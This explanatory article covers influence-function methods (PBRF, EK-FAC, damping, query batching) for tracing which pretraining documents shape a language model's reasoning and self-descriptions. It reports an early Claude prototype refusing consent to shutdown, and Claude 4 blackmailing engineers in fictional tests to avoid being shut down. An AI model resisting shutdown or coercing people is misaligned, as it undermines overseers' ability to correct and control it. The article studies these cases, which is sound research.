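# Influence-function evidence on which pretraining documents shape an AI assistant's reasoning and self-descriptions

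## Training stages and the question of where an answer comes from

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would differ if its training data had changed slightly. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to check whether a few data points strongly affected the result of an analysis. Researchers now use them on language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, to estimate which training texts made a particular output more or less likely.

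Two large studies have done this for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined which training texts influenced an assistant's outputs, including statements about shutdown and survival. They used four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, learn to reason from pretraining data. All six models are now old, so applying either study to current assistants requires newer evidence.

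### Two outputs and their possible origins

Suppose a user asks for the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11). A typical assistant writes out the formula $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, subtracts 3 from 11 and 2 from 6, divides 8 by 4 and answers 2. Ruis and colleagues asked each of their models twenty slope questions.

The other output comes from an early prototype of Claude. Anthropic researchers told it that an experiment was over and asked if it consented to being shut down. The reply included "I do not consent to being shut down" and lines about enjoying life and wanting to go on learning. This is a self-description, meaning a statement an assistant makes about its own nature, goals or wishes.

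The dispute over the slope is whether the model retrieves facts or follows a procedure. Pretraining text contains a lot of worked arithmetic, so a model might have stored "11 − 3 = 8" and "8 / 4 = 2" as separate facts and combined them, or it might have learned a method that works for any pair of points. In a blog post on their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compare a question about the height of Mount Everest with the calculation (7 − 4) × 7. A model can answer the Everest question only by recalling a stored fact, but it could do the calculation either by recalling that 7 − 4 is 3 and 3 × 7 is 21 or by carrying out the operations. Combining remembered steps would be a poor strategy for a subject as structured as arithmetic, but it is possible with numbers this small.

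A correct answer does not show whether a model retrieved it or worked it out with a learned procedure. Researchers would normally test the model on problems missing from its training data, but with trillions of words of training text, nobody can be confident that a simple problem is missing. Ruis and colleagues therefore examined the training text itself. If the model retrieves answers, a few documents containing those answers should contribute strongly, and each question should have its own set. If it uses a learned procedure, many documents should contribute a little each, and the same ones should matter across questions with different numbers.

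The shutdown reply has a wider range of possible origins. Grosse and colleagues place the "stochastic parrot", a model that stitches together phrases from its training text without regard to their meaning, at one extreme. At the other, the model simulates a character in psychological detail, or plans how that character could best reach its goals. They thought this second extreme rather implausible for the models of 2023. Between the two, a model might have learned how certain kinds of characters tend to behave in certain situations without understanding why.

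Here too, the explanations predict different training texts. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, if the model spliced the reply together, the influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the reply, while thematic links would suggest that the model had acquired more general concepts. If planning produced the reply, texts about complex plans might rank highly, but Grosse and colleagues concede that this prediction is weak, because a general ability to plan could come from a huge number of texts, none of which would stand out.

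Nobody at Anthropic thought the prototype could prevent its own shutdown. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) explained that a wish to avoid shutdown matters because whatever a model writes affects what it writes next. If the wish appears early in a long chain of reasoning, it could shape an action much later, when the model has the means to act. Readers cannot tell from the words alone which process produced them, and in the extreme case a model could be giving a misleading picture of its aims.

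### What a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its parameters determine those probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product quickly becomes too small to work with, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the pair has a probability of 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the probability by $e$, about 2.72. Both main studies trace the log-probability of a completion (the text a model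 produced) given its prompt (the text that came before). The prompt and completion together are called a query. The completion can be incorrect. Both sample slope answers in the blog post have the wrong sign, after a reasonable series of steps.

Training uses the same quantity with a minus sign, called the loss. For a sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and parameters $\theta$,

$$\mathcal{L}(z, \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}; \theta).$$

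The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining consists of a very large number of these steps.

The origin of an output is hard to trace because every training document adjusts the same parameters, later documents adjust them again, and the finished model contains no record of which text had which effect.

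### From base model to assistant

Predicting the next token well takes a good deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that poses 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. Continuing it accurately requires the algorithm for long multiplication. By the same argument, continuing a story about two rival colleagues requires some model of what each wants.

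Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the document looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful AI. Anthropic researchers did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

After pretraining, developers use fine-tuning, also known as post-training, to turn the base model into the assistant that answers users. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict text, but the text is now example conversations with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on human judgements or, for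 mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

Fine-tuning used less than 1% of the training tokens for Olmo 3, a recent and fully documented family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents. Fine-tuning came last, first on supervised examples, then on preferences, and then with reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts fine-tuning at about 45 billion tokens across the Olmo 3 family. For SmolLM3, another open model, it gives 37.5 billion tokens of fine-tuning after 11.2 trillion tokens of earlier training.

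The stages overlap more than these figures suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for fine-tuning. When a model is trained this way, some of the text that most resembles an assistant's output comes before fine-tuning.

### Removing a document and training again

Training-data attribution is the attempt to link a model's behaviour to the training examples that shaped it. "Attribution" also commonly means finding sources that support an output, a sense that *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sets aside. An encyclopedia entry on Mount Everest can confirm an assistant's answer even if the assistant was never trained on it, and a text that did shape the answer may not contain it.

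The ideal test is easy to state. Take one document out of the training data, train the model again from the beginning, and compare. If $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability that the original model gives to the shutdown reply, and $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without document $z$, the effect of removing the document is

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta).$$

A result of −0.1 nats would mean that removing the document lowered the reply's log-probability by that amount, which reduces its probability by about 10%. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out retraining.

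Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished assistant, using 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and cost roughly $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went into the base model. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long. Retraining the Olmo base model once for each of 5 million documents would take the same cluster some 640,000 years and cost over $11 trillion. Even 5 million documents is a small sample, since Olmo's pretraining text would yield more than ten billion pieces of that length.

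Two training runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and document order are partly random, and this variation can hide the effect of a single document. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison between models trained with and without the document many times, which is expensive even at small scale. One check in *LoRIF* (2026) used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with just 1,024 training sequences. Removing 50 of those sequences one at a time, under 50 different random seeds, took 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and data order, so that as far as possible only the missing sequence differed.

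The effects of removing single documents do not generally add up to the effect of removing them all together. If fifty web pages explain the slope formula equally well, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, while removing all fifty might change a lot. Matlin and colleagues also distinguish removing a document from giving it slightly more or less weight, and both from replacing part of the training mixture. An estimate for one of these changes does not necessarily hold for another.

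Influence functions estimate how a slight change in the weight given to a training document would have affected the model. They approximate this effect using gradients from the finished model, without retraining it. This still takes so much computation that both main studies scored only a sample of the pretraining data.

### Which documents matter, and how much pretraining explains

An accurate ranking of pretraining documents by their influence on the shutdown reply would show which of them did most to make that reply likely. But because the ranking compares these documents only with one another, and not with fine-tuning data, it would leave open how much of the assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining.

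Grosse and colleagues state that their analysis concerns how a response became part of the model's "initial repertoire for the fine-tuning stage", and does not explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data. In the talk, Grosse called fine-tuning the stage that researchers ultimately want to understand, since a serious failure would probably come from an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective.

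More recent work at Anthropic suggests that pretraining played a larger part in one such failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Training meant to instil good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or some other part of fine-tuning might have generalised badly. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The diagnosis matters because a faulty reward needs a different fix from a faulty expectation about how AIs behave. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue more broadly that researchers should study the training that produces a behaviour,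 not only the finished model.

Marks and colleagues take a similar view of assistants in general, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this account is, and at least one result counts against it. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a stock phrase of AI self-description remained very improbable after four trillion tokens of pretraining, although the pretraining data contained it. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens then made the phrase about 200 times more likely. Influence functions could still rank the pretraining documents by their influence on that phrase, but the ranking would leave out the fine-tuning that made it common.

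## What an influence score estimates

An influence score estimates how much a completion's log-probability would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given document. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the underlying method from statistics into modern machine learning.

### From a document's weight to a completion's probability

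Suppose the training data consist of $N$ documents $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ with the lowest average loss. Now add a document $z_m$ with weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ these are the original parameters. Each training document has weight $1/N$, so $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds one copy of $z_m$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes an existing copy.

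At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Writing $\mathcal{J}$ for the average loss on the original $N$ documents, this means that for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

As $\epsilon$ grows, the parameters have to shift so that the two terms still cancel. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how fast they shift:

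$$H\, \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the loss is smooth and $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem guarantees a single smooth path of solutions $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ starting from the original parameters.

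A shift in billions of parameters means little to a reader, so the last step turns it into a change in the model's output. Let $f(\theta) = \log p(z_c \mid z_p; \theta)$ be the log-probability of the completion $z_c$ given the prompt $z_p$. By the chain rule, $f$ changes at a rate equal to its own gradient multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. Grosse and colleagues compute this product with a replacement for $H$ that suits neural networks better:

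$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^s)^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^s).$$

$\theta^s$ is the parameters at the end of pretraining, whether or not they minimise the loss. A model that has since been fine-tuned needs an extra term. The gradient on the right, with the minus sign, is the direction in which a training step on the document would push those parameters. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to $H$. $I$ is the identity matrix, so $\lambda I$ adds the same positive number $\lambda$, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction. Multiplying by the inverse divides the push in each direction by the damped curvature in that direction. $\nabla_\theta f$ shows which parameter changes make the completion more likely, and $\top$ turns it into a row so that the product is a single number.

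This number is the rate at which $f$ changes with $\epsilon$. Adding one copy of $z_m$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, so its estimated effect is $\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)/N$. Since $N$ is the same for every document, dividing by it changes the size of the scores but not their order.

$G$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so researchers use a compressed form called EK-FAC.

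### A worked example with two parameters

In a model with only two parameters, $G + \lambda I$ might be a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. The loss then curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query gradient is $(1, 1)$, so raising either parameter makes the completion more likely at the same rate. Training on document A would push the first parameter up, and training on document B would push the second up, but less strongly.

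| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the document's loss | (−5, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Score from the plain dot product | 5 | 2 |
| Parameter shift per unit of $\epsilon$ | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Curvature-corrected score | 0.5 | 2 |

Document A ranks first by the plain dot product of the two gradients, with the sign reversed, but B ranks first after dividing by the curvature. The loss is steep in directions that other data have already constrained. Moving the first parameter by one unit raises the loss elsewhere by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 5$ (counting the damping), while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.5. Document A pushes harder, but on a parameter that barely moves. If the training set had 100 documents, one more copy of B would raise the completion's log-probability by about 0.02 nats, and one more copy of A would raise it by about 0.005.

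Koh and Liang describe the inverse curvature as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. When they left out the curvature term for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help it recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them hurt. The curvature term also mattered for Grosse and colleagues' 810-million-parameter language model. When they ranked documents by the plain dot product, the top ones had no noticeable relationship to the query. With the curvature correction, the top documents clearly shared words with it.

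The score also depends on the size of the document's own gradient. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, that gradient is close to zero and so is the score, whatever the document is about.

### How damping changes the ranking

Damping prevents a document that pushes along a direction with almost no curvature from getting an enormous score. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature. Under that rule, the entries 10 and 1 in the example would come from adding 0.5 to raw curvatures of 9.5 and 0.5. Without damping, document B would score 4 instead of 2.

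More damping has the opposite effect. At $\lambda = 5.5$ the entries become 15 and 6, and both documents score one third. Above that, A ranks first. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, as Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence*. According to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), heavy damping makes the calculation more stable but biases the result, because the calculation inverts the damped matrix instead of the true one. If a modest change in damping changes the ranking, the ranking is weak evidence about the training data.

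### Why the classical derivation fails for large networks

The derivation with $H$ assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it, but neither assumption holds for a large neural network.

Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so the parameters can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so $H$ has no inverse and the change in the optimum is not uniquely determined. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation and to avoid overfitting (fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers). The gradient at the final parameters is then not zero, so the equation at the start of the derivation does not hold.

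Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions, as it is at the top of a hill. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign, so a document that raised the completion's probability along such a direction would appear to lower it.

Researchers who compared influence scores with actual retraining often found a poor match, and some concluded that the method was "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch into five parts to find its cause. Two parts were calculation errors, one from treating a curved response as a straight line and the other from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. Both errors were minor in the neural networks they tested, which included a small language model.

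Most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining came from differences in what the two procedures measure. Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while an influence score starts from the trained ones. The influence calculation also includes damping, which holds the parameters near their starting point, a constraint that ordinary retraining lacks. And if the original run stopped early, retraining can change the model simply by training it for longer.

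### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that influence scores do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise a modified objective:

$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

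- The sum over $D_i$ keeps the model's predictions where they were. $h(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training text $x_i$, and $D_i$, the Bregman divergence, is zero when the new output matches the original and positive when the predictions differ. For a language model, this amounts to training on the original model's own probabilities in place of the actual next tokens.
- The term with $\epsilon$ is the loss on the document. A positive $\epsilon$ rewards the model for fitting the document better.
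- The last term keeps the parameters themselves close to $\theta^s$. Its strength $\lambda$ is the damping from the influence formula.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this objective avoids the problems of the classical one. At $\epsilon = 0$, only the $D_i$ sum and the parameter penalty remain. Neither can be negative, and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum however early training stopped. The earlier derivation therefore works again, with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. $G$ combines how the model's outputs respond to each parameter with how the loss curves as the outputs change, but it leaves out the curvature of the outputs themselves. Its curvature is therefore never negative, and adding a positive $\lambda$ guarantees that $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse.

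The influence score is exactly the rate of change of $f$ under the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$. It estimates how the completion's probability would change if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one document slightly better, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values. It does not estimate how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without that document.

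In Bae and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, influence scores matched the PBRF much more closely than they matched retraining. They removed one randomly chosen training image at a time and compared the predicted change in test loss with the measured one. For a simple network, the influence scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF, 0.22 with retraining from the trained parameters and −0.55 with retraining from the original starting point. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. The retraining correlations are rough because they tested only 20 removals per network, but the gap between these and the PBRF correlations is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

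Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled training examples. They also think it is in one respect better than retraining, because it leaves out the effect of longer training, which is unrelated to the removed example. Using the PBRF in place of retraining is a bigger drawback when studying the origins of an assistant's behaviour, since the aim is to learn what happened during the actual training run. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, but say they did not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately want to understand.

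In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) link influence functions more directly to real training through unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step and calculates how the final parameters depend on the weight of one example. They proved that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the classical influence function as training continues, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The proof requires a shrinking step size and convergence to a local minimum, but not a unique optimum. In a small test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. A language model whose training stopped well short of a minimum may be far from that limit.

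They also offer a milder explanation for the poor match with retraining. Random variation between runs can hide the effect of removing one example, so scores that are accurate on average could still correlate poorly with results from a few retrained models.

### Units and signs

Scores for a completion's log-probability are in nats, so a score of 0.1 means the probability of the whole completion rises by about 10.5%, a score of 1 means it is multiplied by $e$, and a negative score means it falls. These changes are relative, so a score of 1 would raise a completion's probability from one in a billion to about 2.7 in a billion.

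Because the estimate is linear, removing a document has the opposite effect to adding it, so removing one with a negative score should make the completion more likely. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang measured influence on the test loss, so helpful examples have negative scores, while Grosse and colleagues measured it on log-probability, which makes those scores positive.

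Grosse and colleagues rarely found scores above 0.1, and no document scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. A typical completion contains much more than one nat of information, so they concluded that many documents had contributed to each completion. They read their scores as the effect of adding one copy of a document, although their formula for the score leaves out the factor $1/N$. This factor affects the absolute sizes of the scores but not their rankings, so the sizes deserve more caution.

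A document can score high without being close in meaning to the query. In one query, an assistant rejected a proposal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, warning of a "race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, a document about parody and misinformation that used the same phrase scored 0.681, enough to nearly double the completion's probability. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage about designing AI agents that avoid causing damage scored 0.126, enough to raise the probability by about 13%.

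### What a local, linear estimate misses

An influence score is a linear extrapolation from a single point, so it is reliable only for small changes. Suppose a completion has a log-probability of −60 and a document has a score of 0.1. By linear extrapolation, adding 1,000 copies of the document would raise the log-probability by 100, to +40, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more training examples at once.

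The estimate also depends on gradients at the end of training, which may reflect little of a document's effect earlier in training. Language models develop circuits, which are groups of parameters that together carry out a computation, such as copying a phrase from earlier in the text. A document might have helped form a circuit and still get a low score, because the finished model already has the circuit, so it predicts the document easily and the document's gradient is small. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits, as well as large reorganisations of how a model represents information. A ranking for the slope question could therefore leave out the documents that first taught the model to subtract.

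An example's influence can change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on the features of plants and animals. It learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. While it was learning the broad distinction, the "dog" example helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. When it began separating mammals from birds, the same example hindered it. Retraining without the dog example produced a similar pattern. Removing examples for only a short period had the largest effect when that period coincided with the peak in estimated influence. The researchers also saw influence change abruptly in language models at known stages of development, but they ran the retraining checks on the small network.

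*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that unrolled differentiation can capture some of this history, including when a document appeared in training and how the step size changed over the run. But it needs copies of the model saved at several points during training, and it takes more computation than an influence function.

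## Computing influence for billions of parameters and millions of documents

Computing influence directly is impractical for a large language model because the curvature matrix is too big to store, let alone invert, and computing a gradient for every pretraining document would take about as much computation as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues developed methods to avoid both problems, and Ruis and colleagues used the same methods with a few further shortcuts.

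A study has perhaps a hundred queries but millions of documents, so Grosse and colleagues save a lot of computation by multiplying each query's gradient by the inverse curvature first. They then take the dot product of the resulting vector with each document's gradient. This way, they multiply by the inverse curvature once per query instead of once per document.

### A curvature matrix that fits in memory

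Earlier studies mostly used an iterative method called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which never writes out the curvature matrix. A program can multiply the curvature by a vector for roughly the cost of computing a gradient, even when the matrix itself would not fit on any computer. Starting from a vector $v$, such as the query gradient, LiSSA repeats the step

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1},$$

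where $\tilde{G}$ is the curvature estimated from a small batch of text and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the process stable. When $r$ stops changing, the equation reduces to $\alpha(G + \lambda I)\,r = v$, so $\alpha r$ is the vector the researchers want. Getting there can take thousands of steps, and each new query starts from the beginning.

Grosse and colleagues instead used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. Fitting this compressed approximation of the curvature matrix takes a lot of computation, but researchers fit it only once per model and can reuse it for every query.

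The full matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters. The first step in compressing it is to treat the layers of the network as independent, which means setting the entries for pairs in different layers to zero. This leaves one square block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

A single block is still far too large. Take a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs. It has 64 million weights, so its block has about $4 \times 10^{15}$ entries. To shrink it further, EK-FAC relies on the form of the layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the input's activation (the number arriving at the layer) multiplied by the gradient at that output. If $a$ is the list of activations and $g$ the list of output gradients, the block is the average of $aa^\top \otimes gg^\top$. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies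 every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. If activations and output gradients vary independently, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

$A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for its output gradients. In the example, $A$ has 16 million entries and $S$ has 256 million, few enough to store easily. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the whole block, because $(A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as the weights, multiplying it by the inverse block gives $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$, so the computer never has to build the full matrix with $4 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

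To estimate $A$ and $S$, researchers run the model on a sample of text and average over many tokens. They compute the output gradients using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Using the actual next tokens in the text would give a different matrix with worse properties.

The method up to this point is called K-FAC. EK-FAC adds a correction to the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions in which the curvature acts separately, and each eigenvalue is the amount of curvature in that direction. Under K-FAC, the eigenvalues of a block are products of the eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$. If $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $S$ has 3 and 0.5, the four combined directions have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5. But if large activations tend to occur together with large output gradients, the true curvature in the first direction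 might be 20. EK-FAC keeps the directions and replaces each product with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. Damping then only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured value before dividing.

The measured values add one number per weight, so the example layer needs 336 million stored numbers, a little over five times its number of weights. Ruis and colleagues estimated about 70 billion curvature numbers for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 320 billion for their 35-billion-parameter model. To save memory, both studies also split $A$ and $S$ into blocks and ignored the entries between blocks. Grosse and colleagues used two blocks for their 52-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues used two for the smaller model and four for the larger.

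### What the approximation leaves out

Both studies calculate influence only through the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token's representation separately. They treat the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, along with the embeddings and normalisation parameters. Grosse and colleagues justify this by saying that feed-forward layers contain most of the parameters and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, but they expect to miss some influence. The omission is probably more serious for reasoning, since Ruis and colleagues point out that some forms of reasoning take place in attention. A document that mainly taught the model which numbers in a slope question to combine could therefore score too low.

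Without the entries between layers, the matrix also cannot represent how changing one layer alters the effect of changing another, as happens when two layers learn to work together.

The approximation also loses part of the correlation between tokens. A document's gradient is a sum over its $T$ tokens, and the average square of that sum grows in proportion to $T$ if the terms are unrelated and to $T^2$ if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the growth rate to vary by direction, since a document's topic persists from token to token while grammatical roles change. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but measured the corrected eigenvalues on whole documents. The curvature along each chosen direction is therefore right on average, although the directions may be slightly wrong.

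### The check against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC's accuracy against the PBRF, the small adjustment to a finished model that influence scores estimate. They used small networks, for which they could calculate the PBRF by running the adjustment until it converged. Some of the networks predicted the strength of concrete or the energy use of buildings, and others classified images of digits, clothing and everyday objects.

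For each task they picked a test example, estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss, and correlated the estimates with the PBRF. They repeated this for ten test examples and averaged the results. They also ran the comparison on their 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries, including the shutdown reply. For this model they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimisation steps.

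EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than the plain dot product of the gradients on every task. For several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even counting the time to fit it.

EK-FAC and the dot product rank clearly different documents highest. Grosse and colleagues ranked 100,000 pretraining documents for a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Of the top 50 documents, 36 contained key words from the query with EK-FAC, compared with 10 with the dot product. For the shutdown reply, the dot product ranked a craft tutorial first. EK-FAC's top document was a talk about the 300 Spartans, which also has little to do with AI but shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply.

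The check supports using EK-FAC to approximate the influence formula. It is weaker evidence about how well EK-FAC works on the 52-billion-parameter model, because Grosse and colleagues did not make this comparison on that model.

### Searching the pretraining data

Once the curvature has been estimated, the remaining cost is computing the document gradients. Doing this for all the pretraining data would cost millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would have to repeat the computation for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this cost.

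Their first was to pick promising documents with TF-IDF, a standard keyword-search technique, and compute gradients only for those. Each token gets a weight that depends on its rarity. If $C$ is the number of documents in the collection and a token appears in $n$ of them, the weight is

$$\log\left(\frac{C - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5} + 1\right).$$

A document's score is the sum of the weights of the tokens it shares with the query, and rarer tokens have higher weights. In a collection of a million documents, a token found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a token found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. The researchers ran the influence calculation only on the 10,000 highest-scoring documents for each query.

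The keyword filter takes little compute, but it can remove influential documents before anyone calculates their influence. For example, a story about a dying traveller might influence the shutdown reply through its theme, but the filter would discard it because it shares few words with the reply. The filter also makes queries hard to compare, because if two queries have different influential documents, the cause could be the model or the keyword search.

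The second method, query batching, avoids this bias by searching unfiltered text, and it shares the gradient computation between queries. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, take its dot product with many query vectors, and discard it. The query vectors are hard to hold in memory because each is as large as all the feed-forward layers together. Keeping them on disk would not help, since reading a gradient back takes longer than recomputing it.

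Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query vectors. A layer's gradient is a sum of one matrix per token, each the product of a column and a row, so the gradient of a short query contains only a few independent patterns. Multiplying by the inverse curvature makes the gradient less simple, but they found that 32 column-and-row pairs still reproduced the influence scores with negligible error. For the layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, this reduces storage from 64 million numbers to 640,000 per query, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

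Even with batching, the researchers could search only part of the pretraining data. To decide how much was enough, they used the distribution of scores to estimate how many random documents they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword search. For most queries, the estimate was about 5 million. In later experiments they scanned at least 10 million documents, or over 5 billion tokens.

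Ruis and colleagues used only query batching. They went through the training data in the order their models had seen it and took six documents at random from each batch. The resulting 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, therefore resemble the full pretraining data in content and in when the models saw them. They fitted the curvature on 100,000 documents chosen in the same way. With 100 queries per model, each scan produced 500 million scores.

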